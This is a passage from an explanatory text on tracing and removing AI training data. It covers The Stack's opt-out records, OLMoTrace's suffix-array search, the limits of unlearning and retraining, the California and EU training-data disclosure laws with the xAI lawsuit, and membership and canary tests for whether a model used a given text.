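For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took 220.92 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and could download 137.36 million of the repositories. These held 51.76 billion files. The team used hashes to find duplicates and kept one copy of each file, which left 5.28 billion.

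The team wanted only code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. The log listed a licence for 26.4 million repositories whose owners had set one on the website. The team ran a program to look for licence files in the others. They found no licence for more than 80% of the repositories, and left those out.

Copied files made it harder to decide what to include, since one file may sit in several repositories under different licences. Kocetkov and colleagues included a file if at least one of its repositories had a permissive licence. A programmer who wrongly pastes restricted code into a permissively licensed project can therefore bring it into the dataset. The team also misclassified as permissive three licences that require people to share their changes on the same terms. Because each file's record includes its licence, they could find the affected files and remove them from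 the next version.

The Stack has since had two successors, which trace files differently.

| Version | Source of the code | Full size | How a file is traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (2022) | Downloads from GitHub | 6.4 TB | Hash, commit, licence and one repository |
| The Stack v2 (2024) | Software Heritage, a public archive of source code | 67.5 TB | Archive identifier, with the contents stored separately |
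| The Stack v3 (2026) | GitHub as of August 2025 | 113.7 TB | Hash, commit, licence and every repository with an identical copy |

Software Heritage computes its identifiers from the archived material itself, as *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) explains. The Software Heritage identifiers in The Stack v2 therefore can't lead to different files later, unlike the links in LAION-5B.

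Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* reports that the third version's full corpus keeps near-copies and gives each group of them a number, so a programmer who finds one copy of her file can look up the edited ones. This would have helped in the earlier clinic example, where a search by source address missed 250 mirrored documents. The corpus also lists 28.3 billion files whose contents it leaves out, mostly because they were binary, too large or in no recognised language. Each has a path and a commit, so an auditor can see which files these rules excluded and fetch them from GitHub if they are still there.

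The third version has better records than the first, but looser rules on licences. The first left out repositories with no detected licence, while the third keeps such files. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a file without a licence grants the public no right to reuse it. It also reports that the team found a bug in the second version's deduplication, which had discarded more files than intended.

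### Asking for removal

A programmer can check whether The Stack includes her code by typing her GitHub username into a web page called "Am I in The Stack?". If her code is there, the page links to a removal request on GitHub. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), this takes two clicks for someone already logged in. The request comes from the account that owns the repositories, so BigCode can verify it automatically. In the first version of the process, programmers had to fill in a form and wait for someone to check it by hand.

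Owners can ask BigCode to remove all or some of their repositories, and can include their commits and posts in GitHub's discussion threads. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, BigCode keeps a list of approved requests so that it can leave the same code out of future versions, since the next crawl would otherwise collect it again.

Only the owner of a repository can ask to opt out, which excludes many of the people who wrote the code. In July 2026, in the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the open-source operating system NixOS objected to being in the dataset but had no power to opt out for the organisation. Another member offered to put the question to the project's steering committee. Other contributors welcomed the use of their code, so any decision will go against some contributors' wishes.

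The other difficulty is that permissive licences let anyone copy the code into their own repository, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that these copies are hard to remove when the original owner opts out.

Unlike NudeNet's distributors, BigCode prepared a way to reach people who had already downloaded the data. To get the files, users must share an email address and accept the terms of use in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. They agree to switch to the newest usable version when the maintainers announce one, and to require the same terms of anyone they share the data with. By May 2023, people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. BigCode can email them, but it has no way to check whether they have replaced their copies.

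### How many requests BigCode met

The project's papers give counts for three rounds of removals.

| Model | Who had opted out | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (December 2022) | 9 people with 299 repositories | 138 repositories |
| StarCoder (May 2023) | 44 people | Their repositories, number not given |
| StarCoder2 (February 2024) | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, with 22,066 files |

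*SantaCoder* (2023) explains that the other 161 repositories in the first row had no permissive licence and had never been in the dataset, so the row does not mean that BigCode refused half the requests. The figures in the last row, from *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), come to about one file in 30,000, so the developers lost almost no training data to the removals.

Requests then rose sharply. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* counts 1,664 entries in the project's later opt-out list. A user in a Hugging Face discussion, *Opt-out form*, put the number above 1,700 and said that BigCode did not seem to have acted on even the earliest requests. Neither source shows how many requests BigCode eventually met. One request may cover dozens of repositories, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much code people wanted removed.

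Some people waited years for BigCode to remove their code from The Stack, although it had planned to update the dataset every three months. Version 1.2 left out the code of people who had asked for removal by 9 February 2023. Version 1.3 covers requests made before 29 July 2026, almost three and a half years later. It also drops repositories whose owners are no longer on GitHub, which should help people who could not log in to ask because they had closed their accounts.

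Even a removal that appears in a new version may have little effect at first. *Legal issue(s)* contains a single developer's account of this. The developer, who posts as arborelia, complained that the checking page listed their code as removed from version 2.1 while Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1. The developer also said that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on the older version, despite requiring its own users to update.

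### Dolma and OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI has tried to make ordinary web text as open to inspection as The Stack made code. *Dolma* (2024) introduced a corpus of three trillion tokens. The institute released the text and the code used to filter it, and trained a small language model, OLMo-1B, to test the corpus. It has since published the training data for larger OLMo models.

If the clinic's patients' letters were in this corpus, a developer could search the text for them, look up the pages they came from, and run the published filters again without those pages. The institute has also said which of its models trained on which data, so the developer could identify the models trained on the letters. Someone who wanted to know whether a closed model had trained on them would have to rely on that model's developer or on a membership test.

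The records can still omit objections that publishers made to the supplier of the text. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, and publishers have sent Common Crawl legal requests to leave their sites out. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing all the requests it had received, because many people who used its data did not know about them. Dataset makers can now check their source addresses against the list. Before that, a maker could have documented every page correctly without knowing that a publisher had objected.

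### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

A corpus of trillions of tokens is still hard to search after it is released. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the largest model covered, the tool searched 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data.

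The tool depends on an index called a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. If the whole training text were "the cat sat on the mat", the list would run:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose a model writes "the cat slept", which falls alphabetically between the fifth and sixth entries. One of those two neighbours must share the longest opening with it, so the tool needs to compare only them, and finds that the longest match is "the cat". It repeats this search starting from each token in the model's answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It also ignores matches that run past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.

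An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, contains 105,111 possible passages, but the tool needs only 458 lookups. Each lookup repeatedly halves the list, so searching 4.6 trillion entries would take about 42 comparisons.

Most matches are uninteresting phrases such as "at the end of the day". In the second step, the tool estimates how surprising each match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Five common tokens that each make up 1% of the text give 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. Three rare tokens that each make up a millionth of the text give one in a billion billion, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. The tool keeps the most surprising matches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an average answer.

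Third, it retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. Fourth, it merges overlapping matches and combines excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's question and the model's answer, giving more weight to unusual words. The first three steps use the most computing resources and took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of fast storage.

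In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data and gave the address of a web page containing them, so a reader could judge whether the page was reliable. In another, a line of arithmetic in the model's solution to a competition problem appeared word for word in its fine-tuning data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer or supports what the model wrote. The model may have learned the fact about the Space Needle from a differently worded page, which the tool would not find. If 5,000 pages contain the same phrase, the tool displays ten of them at random, and nothing suggests that those ten mattered more than the others. The documents are not always relevant either. With an earlier version of the settings, a human expert gave the top document an average relevance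 score of 1.90 out of 3.

Small changes in wording can hide a passage's source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on copied code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace outperformed another method on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than the other method, because every new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many unrelated files shared. A programmer searching a model's output for her own code could therefore easily miss it.

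OLMoTrace is most useful for finding documents worth reading. If OLMo repeated a sentence from a patient's letter, OLMoTrace would probably find the letter. Other people could find it the same way, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool makes private and copyrighted text in the training data easier to expose.

### Retraining

After the letters are removed from the dataset, the surest way to remove them from the model is to retrain it from scratch. Hughes and colleagues report that StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, took 320,256 chip-hours to train on A100 graphics chips. That is about 26 days on the 512 chips BigCode used. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $640,000. If BigCode had kept to its plan of updating The Stack every three months and had retrained the model each time, training would have occupied those chips for about 104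 days a year.

Nobody would pay to retrain a model for a single removal request, so in practice developers apply removals to the next model. The 44 people who opted out before StarCoder was trained had their data excluded at almost no cost, but a request made a month later could only take effect in a successor model, if there was one.

Retraining a model on corrected data can also change its behaviour very little. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on The Stack's Python files, then found that the files contained problems from HumanEval, the programming test they used to evaluate the models. They deleted 292 files with exact copies of the problems and trained again. The share of problems the model could solve within 100 attempts fell from 37.0% to 36.0%. On a larger collection that included code under all licences, deleting 291 files raised the score from 44.0% to 45.5%. The team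 suspected that the models were too small to have memorised the answers. They had also searched only for exact copies, so reworded versions of the problems may have remained.

### Unlearning

*Unlearning* is an attempt to get the same result with far less computation than repeating the whole of training. The developer trains the existing model a little more, pushing it away from the unwanted material while trying to preserve everything else it can do.

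A. Feder Cooper and colleagues describe the limits of such methods in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). They argue that removing information from a model and preventing it from producing certain outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. A model that has lost every trace of the clinic's letters could still name a patient's illness if a newspaper article in its training data mentioned it. A filter that blocks the patient's name does not change the letters' influence on the weights. A user can also supply the missing information in a prompt, and the model will work with it as before.

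Experiments suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of models after unlearning. Developers commonly round weights to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before rounding, and 83% after rounding to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of the change. Someone who downloads an open model and compresses it to run on a laptop could unintentionally restore the deleted material.

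*GUDA*, a method presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses unlearning to estimate how an image generator would have behaved without a group of training images, such as those in one artistic style. An approximate answer may be good enough for this purpose, but it is much less satisfactory for a patient who wants to know that her letter is gone.

In 2023, BigCode called removing specific information from trained weights an open technical challenge. To try to avoid the need for it, BigCode used a detector to find names, email addresses, passwords and keys in the code, and masked them before training StarCoder. The detector made mistakes, but masking kept whatever it caught out of the training data.

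### When removing an image changes nothing

Even exact removal may not change what a model produces. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a study of image generators in *Nature Communications*. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes their main finding, that the more images a generator trains on, the less any one of them affects a particular output. Dai and Gifford call this *attribution decay*. With enough training data, they could often remove any single image, or every image by one artist, and the generated picture barely changed.

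To test this directly on an ordinary model, the researchers would have had to retrain it once for every image they wanted to remove. Instead, they built a *diffusion ensemble* of many small models, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every model trained on it, which gave an exact result rather than the estimate that unlearning provides.

For each generated picture, they produced the alternatives that would result from removing each piece of training data in turn. They then measured the distance between the original picture and the alternative that differed most from it. If *x* is the original and *x*₋ᵢ is the version without item *i*, this distance, the *counterfactual radius*, is

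*r* = maxᵢ *d*(*x*, *x*₋ᵢ).

A small radius means that no single removal would have changed the picture much. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius *r* shrank as the number of images *n* grew, following an inverse power law (*r* ∝ *n*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is positive). If *a* were 0.5, four times as many images would halve the radius.

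They checked whether the unusual design had caused the result. At a small scale, they trained 1,282 models in the ordinary way, with different data left out, and found the same decline. The decline also persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single item, and when they used four measures of similarity. The ensembles' images were about as good as those of 24 conventional models trained on the same data.

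This is strong evidence about the models they tested, but LAION-5B has roughly 36,000 times as many images as their largest dataset. The trend suggests that a single image would matter even less at that size, though nobody has tested this. MIT also notes that the result may not hold for language models.

Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to a piece of data if removing that data leaves the output unchanged. This is reasonable for one image at a time, but the training images may still have influenced the output together. Voters collectively decide an election won by a thousand votes, even though removing any one vote wouldn't change the result. Likewise, if ten sites publish near-copies of a photograph, removing any one may change nothing because the other nine remain.

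The finding means that an artist who gets her pictures removed from a dataset may gain less than she hopes, because a model retrained without them might still produce much the same images. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts will need other ways to decide whether a model has copied a work. The finding is less relevant to someone whose private photograph is in the data, since she may object to anyone holding it or training on it, whatever the model produces.

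The ensemble could make some corrections much easier, since a developer can switch off a few components in moments. But the developer would need a record of which images were used to train each component. Removing thousands of images scattered across the data could also disable most of the ensemble, and then somebody would have to retrain it.

### Proving what a model trained on

All these corrections depend on knowing which dataset a model was trained on. Arborelia had to trust BigCode's statement about which version was used for StarCoder2. A cryptographic proof could establish this without anyone having to trust the developer.

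*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces one for fine-tuning. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any item would change this final hash, so publishing it commits the developer to the whole dataset without revealing the contents. The commitment also covers a list of the data's sources, licences and processing, and limits on how much of each kind of data the training may use.

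During training, the system generates a *zero-knowledge proof* for each step, which lets an outsider verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private numbers in it. Each proof shows that the developer drew the batch from the committed dataset by the stated rule and updated the weights with the stated method. The system then combines these proofs into one that links the public starting model, the dataset and the finished weights. If the developer secretly added other data, the finished weights would not match the proof.

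Checking the final proof, which is about 4 to 6 megabytes, takes less than 200 milliseconds. Producing it is much slower because each training step needs 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of extra computing. For a run of 10,000 steps, that would add about two to three and a half days if the system handled them one at a time. The simplified arithmetic that makes the proofs practical also raises a standard measure of the model's error in predicting text by 2 to 3%.

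These figures are for LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Proving all of a large model's training would take far longer. StarCoderBase was trained on a trillion tokens. If proving each 2,048-token passage took 16.8 seconds, a single machine would need about 260 years, and proving updates to all the weights would take even longer. A proof of fine-tuning also gives no information about the data used to train the starting model, which may include the clinic's letters.

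The proof also cannot show that the dataset's description is true, and neither can a hash. Suppose a supplier scrapes novels from a pirate site and lists them as out of copyright. A developer who hashes the novels together with the false label and trains on them as promised can still publish a valid proof. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

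## Training data summaries required by law in California and the European Union

Two laws now require developers to publicly describe their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has required a summary for each new general-purpose model since August 2025, and since August 2026 EU officials have been able to fine developers who don't publish one. Neither law requires a list of individual documents or works.

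### What California requires

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 1 January 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics that developers must cover on their websites. The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected it, and how they cleaned it.

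The law also applies to people who substantially modify a system. A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a collection from Hugging Face may therefore have to state whether the collection contains copyrighted material. The company might struggle to find out, since Mahari and colleagues found that licence labels on Hugging Face were often missing or too permissive.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Shen and colleagues recount that an early version required "a description" of the datasets. After opponents objected that the bill was technically unworkable and threatened trade secrets, a committee changed this to "a high-level summary". The Senate later let developers give the number of data points as a range.

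AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

### What the EU requires

In the EU, every developer must fill in the same form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different levels of detail for different sources, partly to protect trade secrets.

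| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Other public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
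| User data | The products it came from |
| Model-written data | Names of the models, if they are on the market |

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion. C4 has 156 billion tokens, so this developer would not have to name it. The template also does not count a filtered version of a collection as a new dataset. A developer who trained on someone else's filtered version of Common Crawl might name only Common Crawl, and readers would not learn who had filtered the data.

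The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably recover the information.

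### How three companies answered

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that its data "may be protected by copyright" and that some of it "may include personal information". According to Shen and colleagues, Google's California statement is similarly brief and covers products from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's is the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their statements on these early ones, so later statements may be just as vague.

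The EU summaries are easier to compare because the companies answer the same questions in each. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5.

| Question | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
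|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | None named | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Crawler | GPTBot | A link to a list | ClaudeBot |
| Crawling dates | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Only a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Main domains crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com |
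| Models that wrote training data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed others | Kinds of model only |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" hash matching | Filtering that "may" cover CSAM | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking |

None of the companies named the sites it had crawled. The template requires a list of names, and an answer such as "legal and government resources" does not meet that requirement. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also promises rights holders a list of the top 10%. The companies have a partial excuse, because one passage in the Commission's notice describes the required answer as a "summarised narrative".

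OpenAI and Anthropic also did not specify which Common Crawl snapshots they used. Meta left out the same detail in 2023, which is one reason the RedPajama team could not rebuild LLaMA's training data.

OpenAI's two summaries appear to disagree about dates. In its California summary, OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary gives a crawling period that starts in 2013, two years before the company was founded. The earlier date may refer to another organisation's crawl or to the age of the pages, but OpenAI does not explain it.

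Google's summary covers Gemini 3 Pro and seven later models, and names the Gemini 3 family as a source of their model-written training data. Presumably some of the later models were trained on output from earlier ones, but a reader cannot tell which. OpenAI's answer is more useful because the company had already named GPT-5.4 as a source for GPT-5.5, so someone investigating an odd behavior in GPT-6 Astra can trace a possible origin through both models.

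Some other details are useful leads too. For example, Anthropic discloses that part of its data came from "acquired physical texts". Without this disclosure, a novelist whose books were never online would have had little reason to think Claude might have trained on them.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin searches for these summaries and grades them using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each received a D+ for usefulness, and Gemini 3 Pro received a C. Gemini's grade is surprising given how little Google named, so the grades may not be a good guide for someone looking for their own data. Several small developers of open models did much better,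 including the French company Pleias, which received an A+.

The summaries were also hard to find. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the researchers say they found some of them almost by accident. Several were late. Developers must publish a summary by the time a model reaches the EU market, but Google's is dated July 2026, although Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days before fines became possible. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

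### A patient's search

A patient in the earlier clinic example might want to know whether these three models were trained on her letter. She wrote the letter, so she probably owns its copyright as well as having privacy rights over what it reveals.

From the California statements, she can learn only that the data may include personal information. With the EU summaries, she can start by looking up the clinic's site in Common Crawl's public index. If her letter is there, OpenAI and Anthropic may have had a copy, though they may also have discarded it. The Olmo 3 pipeline discarded more than 96% of its web documents, and other developers filter heavily too.

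The crawlers' names are more useful. If the clinic kept its server logs, its staff can check whether GPTBot or ClaudeBot requested the page. This works less well for Google, whose crawlers also collect pages for its search engine. Site owners refuse AI training through a separate setting, so staff cannot tell from a visit how Google used the page.

A list of the top 10% of domains might have helped her, because the clinic's site had about 4,000 pages in the dataset and could well have been on it. An illustrator's site with 30 drawings would probably be too small to be included. Even for a listed site, the list would show only that the developer had used something from it.

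She could also ask the companies whether they used protected works from an unlisted domain. The Commission recommends that they answer such questions from rights holders, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that they do not have to reply.

She can also ask under privacy law, but Anthropic warns that its ability to find one person's information is limited because it does not link training data to individuals. It invites people to send the prompt and a screenshot if Claude reveals their data, but this would help her only if Claude had already repeated the letter. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for a request that gives only a name, but less convincing if she supplies a distinctive sentence, since a developer with an index like OLMoTrace's could search for it in seconds.

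Researchers at UCLA and USC sent data access requests to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the researchers' question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why transparency laws can fail people like this patient. The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. The researchers listed the minimum disclosure for each of several aims and considered whether anyone could check it. These are their entries on personal data and copyright:

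| Aim | Minimum disclosure | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data include citizens' personal information | A description of the contents and collection | Regulators may need the dataset, or complaints about what a model reveals |
| Choose products that don't use personal data | A description of the contents | Users have no way to test this thoroughly |
| Find out whether a model used one's own name and likeness | An answer about that item | Users can test what the model reveals, but cannot rule out use |
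| Be sure of copyright protection | An answer about that work | Only with the training data |
| Ensure that developers follow copyright and licensing law | Licence information | Hard for regulators, who may have to rely on owners' complaints |
| Ensure that developers follow other services' terms of use | A description of the collection | Possibly, if the other service had watermarked its output |

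The patient needs an answer about her own letter, and no current law requires developers to give one.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires companies to do and what anyone makes them do. Campaigners for AI transparency often cite food labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues found that US officials had done little to enforce the labeling rules. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

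AB 2013 may be even harder to enforce, because nobody can measure the share of licensed text in a finished model the way a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice. The law also names no agency to enforce it. A private person who sued would have to show that the missing disclosure itself had cost them money, and could not collect civil penalties even if they won.

The *impact gap* remains even if disclosures are accurate and complete. People may not understand them, or may have no better product to switch to. Shen and colleagues point out that every model that is good at writing news might need copyrighted articles in its training data. Companies may also respond in ways that make the disclosures less useful. After US law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for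 leaving it out. An AI company could similarly say that its data "may include personal information", which is unlikely to be false but does not help anyone choose between models.

The researchers recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else. AIAL already interprets the EU summaries in this way, but it can compare only what companies publish, so it cannot find the patient's letter either.

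### Lists and reasons

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not make developers accountable, because it would not show why they chose those contents. For example, outsiders do not know how the companies' crawlers find and prioritise new pages, which can favour older, well-connected English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards often makes improvised decisions look orderly, so readers may not realise that the dataset's makers could have chosen differently.

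C4 supports this argument, because nobody could have learned from a list of its pages whose writing the blocklist had removed. But the argument matters less to the patient, because a list would tell her what she wants to know even without an explanation of how the crawler reached her letter.

Orr also cites the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose and found that the make-up of training data was still among the most opaque subjects. But companies can earn credit for quite general information. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for data acquisition methods with a passage naming broad sources such as the public web, contractors and users who had opted in. A company could improve its score with more answers like this without giving the patient anything to search.

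### xAI's case against California

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block AB 2013. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets, and that the law is too vague. According to Popular AI, xAI also argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what data to collect.

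This argument has some force, since choosing data can take expensive experiments, as it did for FineWeb, and a competitor could save a lot of money by copying the results. xAI also argues that AB 2013 does not make clear how the information would help consumers, and that competitors would be the ones to benefit. Shen and colleagues note that this objection is similar to the specification gap they describe, although they want disclosures to be more useful and xAI wants to avoid making them.

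California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product and that they help people compare systems and understand where biases might come from. It also argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state's claim that transparency serves "an important governmental interest".

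The wording matters because xAI and California disagree about which legal test applies. xAI wants *strict scrutiny*, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal instead applied *intermediate scrutiny*, a less demanding test, because the disclosures were probably commercial speech. He refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

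xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so a ruling for either side would not settle the constitutional questions.

California can argue that AB 2013 threatens no trade secrets partly because the law requires so little detail. A law that required full source lists would be more useful to the clinic's patient but harder to defend against trade secret claims. Requiring companies to answer questions about individual documents might be a better compromise, since one answer reveals little about how a company chose its data. Companies would still have to limit the number of questions, because a rival who could ask millions could map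 much of the dataset.

### Records that may not exist

Another bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), was closer to what the patient needs. As introduced in February 2025, it would have let copyright owners sue a developer who failed to give them a list of materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. Because the bill concerned copyright, it would have helped her as the letter's author but not as a patient.

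That December, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers not to require companies to tell copyright holders whether they had used their works. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that Gray pointed to the company's growing collaboration with copyright holders, such as its contract with the Associated Press. Such agreements do not help someone who has never had a contract with OpenAI.

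A more practical objection is that developers may not have the information. Goodwin (2025) noted in discussing AB 2013 that some sources of training data lack clear provenance or licensing information. The problem would be worse under a law like AB 412, because a developer can describe a collection in general terms without knowing who owns each item in it.

But developers can recover some missing records by tracing datasets back to their makers, as Mahari and colleagues did for licences, though this takes time.

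Developers also don't need to know who owns a work to find out whether they used it. If the owner supplies the text, the developer can search the training data for it. A developer who has deleted the data cannot do this, which is a good reason to make allowances for older models, as the EU does. Deletion is a weaker excuse for new models, because addresses and hashes take up little storage space.

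### Testing the model from outside

If a company will not answer, the patient could try to test the model herself. A simple membership test measures how well the model predicts each token of her letter from the tokens before it. For a letter of *n* tokens, the average error is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If *L* is below some limit, the test classifies the letter as training data.

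But *L* can be low for other reasons. A letter asking to move an appointment is easy to predict because thousands of people have written something similar. Better tests compare the result with results from models that did not train on the text. For a leading language model, however, training a similar enough model for comparison would cost far too much.

Even a low rate of false positives can make a test misleading. Suppose 10,000 people each test whether a model trained on a letter they wrote, and it trained on 100 of the letters. A test that detects 60% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 60 true positives and 99 false ones, so any given positive result would probably be wrong.

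She might instead give the model the first half of her letter and see whether it writes the rest. An exact continuation of a long and unusual passage seems like strong evidence that the model was trained on it, though not proof. Shen and colleagues cite *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), in which Ken Ziyu Liu and others found that a model can assemble a passage from overlapping or altered fragments without having seen it whole.

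This finding also creates a problem for rules that count a document as used only if the training data contains an exact match. If a law defined a match as five consecutive words, a developer could change every fifth word and truthfully report no match. A model might still learn the original from several copies with different changes.

Some newer tests look for whole datasets instead of single documents. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, use the accidental patterns that a dataset teaches a model. In a collection of posts labelled by emotion, for example, the word "Monday" might occur mostly in sad posts. They train a model on that collection alone and measure how strongly it links each keyword with each label. They then take the same measurements on the model under investigation and correlate the two sets. A high correlation suggests that the second model also trained on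 the collection.

On average, this method worked better than the four others tested on emotions, medical texts and the native languages of people writing in English. But it requires the dataset and access to the model's internals, and the tests used classifiers, not chatbots. It might help someone check whether a downloaded classifier had trained on a known collection. The patient could not use it, having only one letter and no access to GPT-6 Astra's internals.

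A site owner who plans ahead can run a better test by publishing a *canary*, a string that occurs nowhere else. The owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in a page. Later, the owner checks which of the 1,000 the model assigns the highest probability. If the model was not trained on the page, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, so the owner knows the false-positive rate. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the developer's filters may have removed the string, or the model may not have learned it from one page. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities.

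All these methods test for something the tester already suspects is in the data. They cannot show that a summary is complete, because nobody knows which omitted sources to test for. They also cannot confirm that a company used more than 10 trillion tokens or had permission to use them. A cryptographic proof could tie a model to a particular dataset, but only if the developer cooperated.

### Inspecting the data in court

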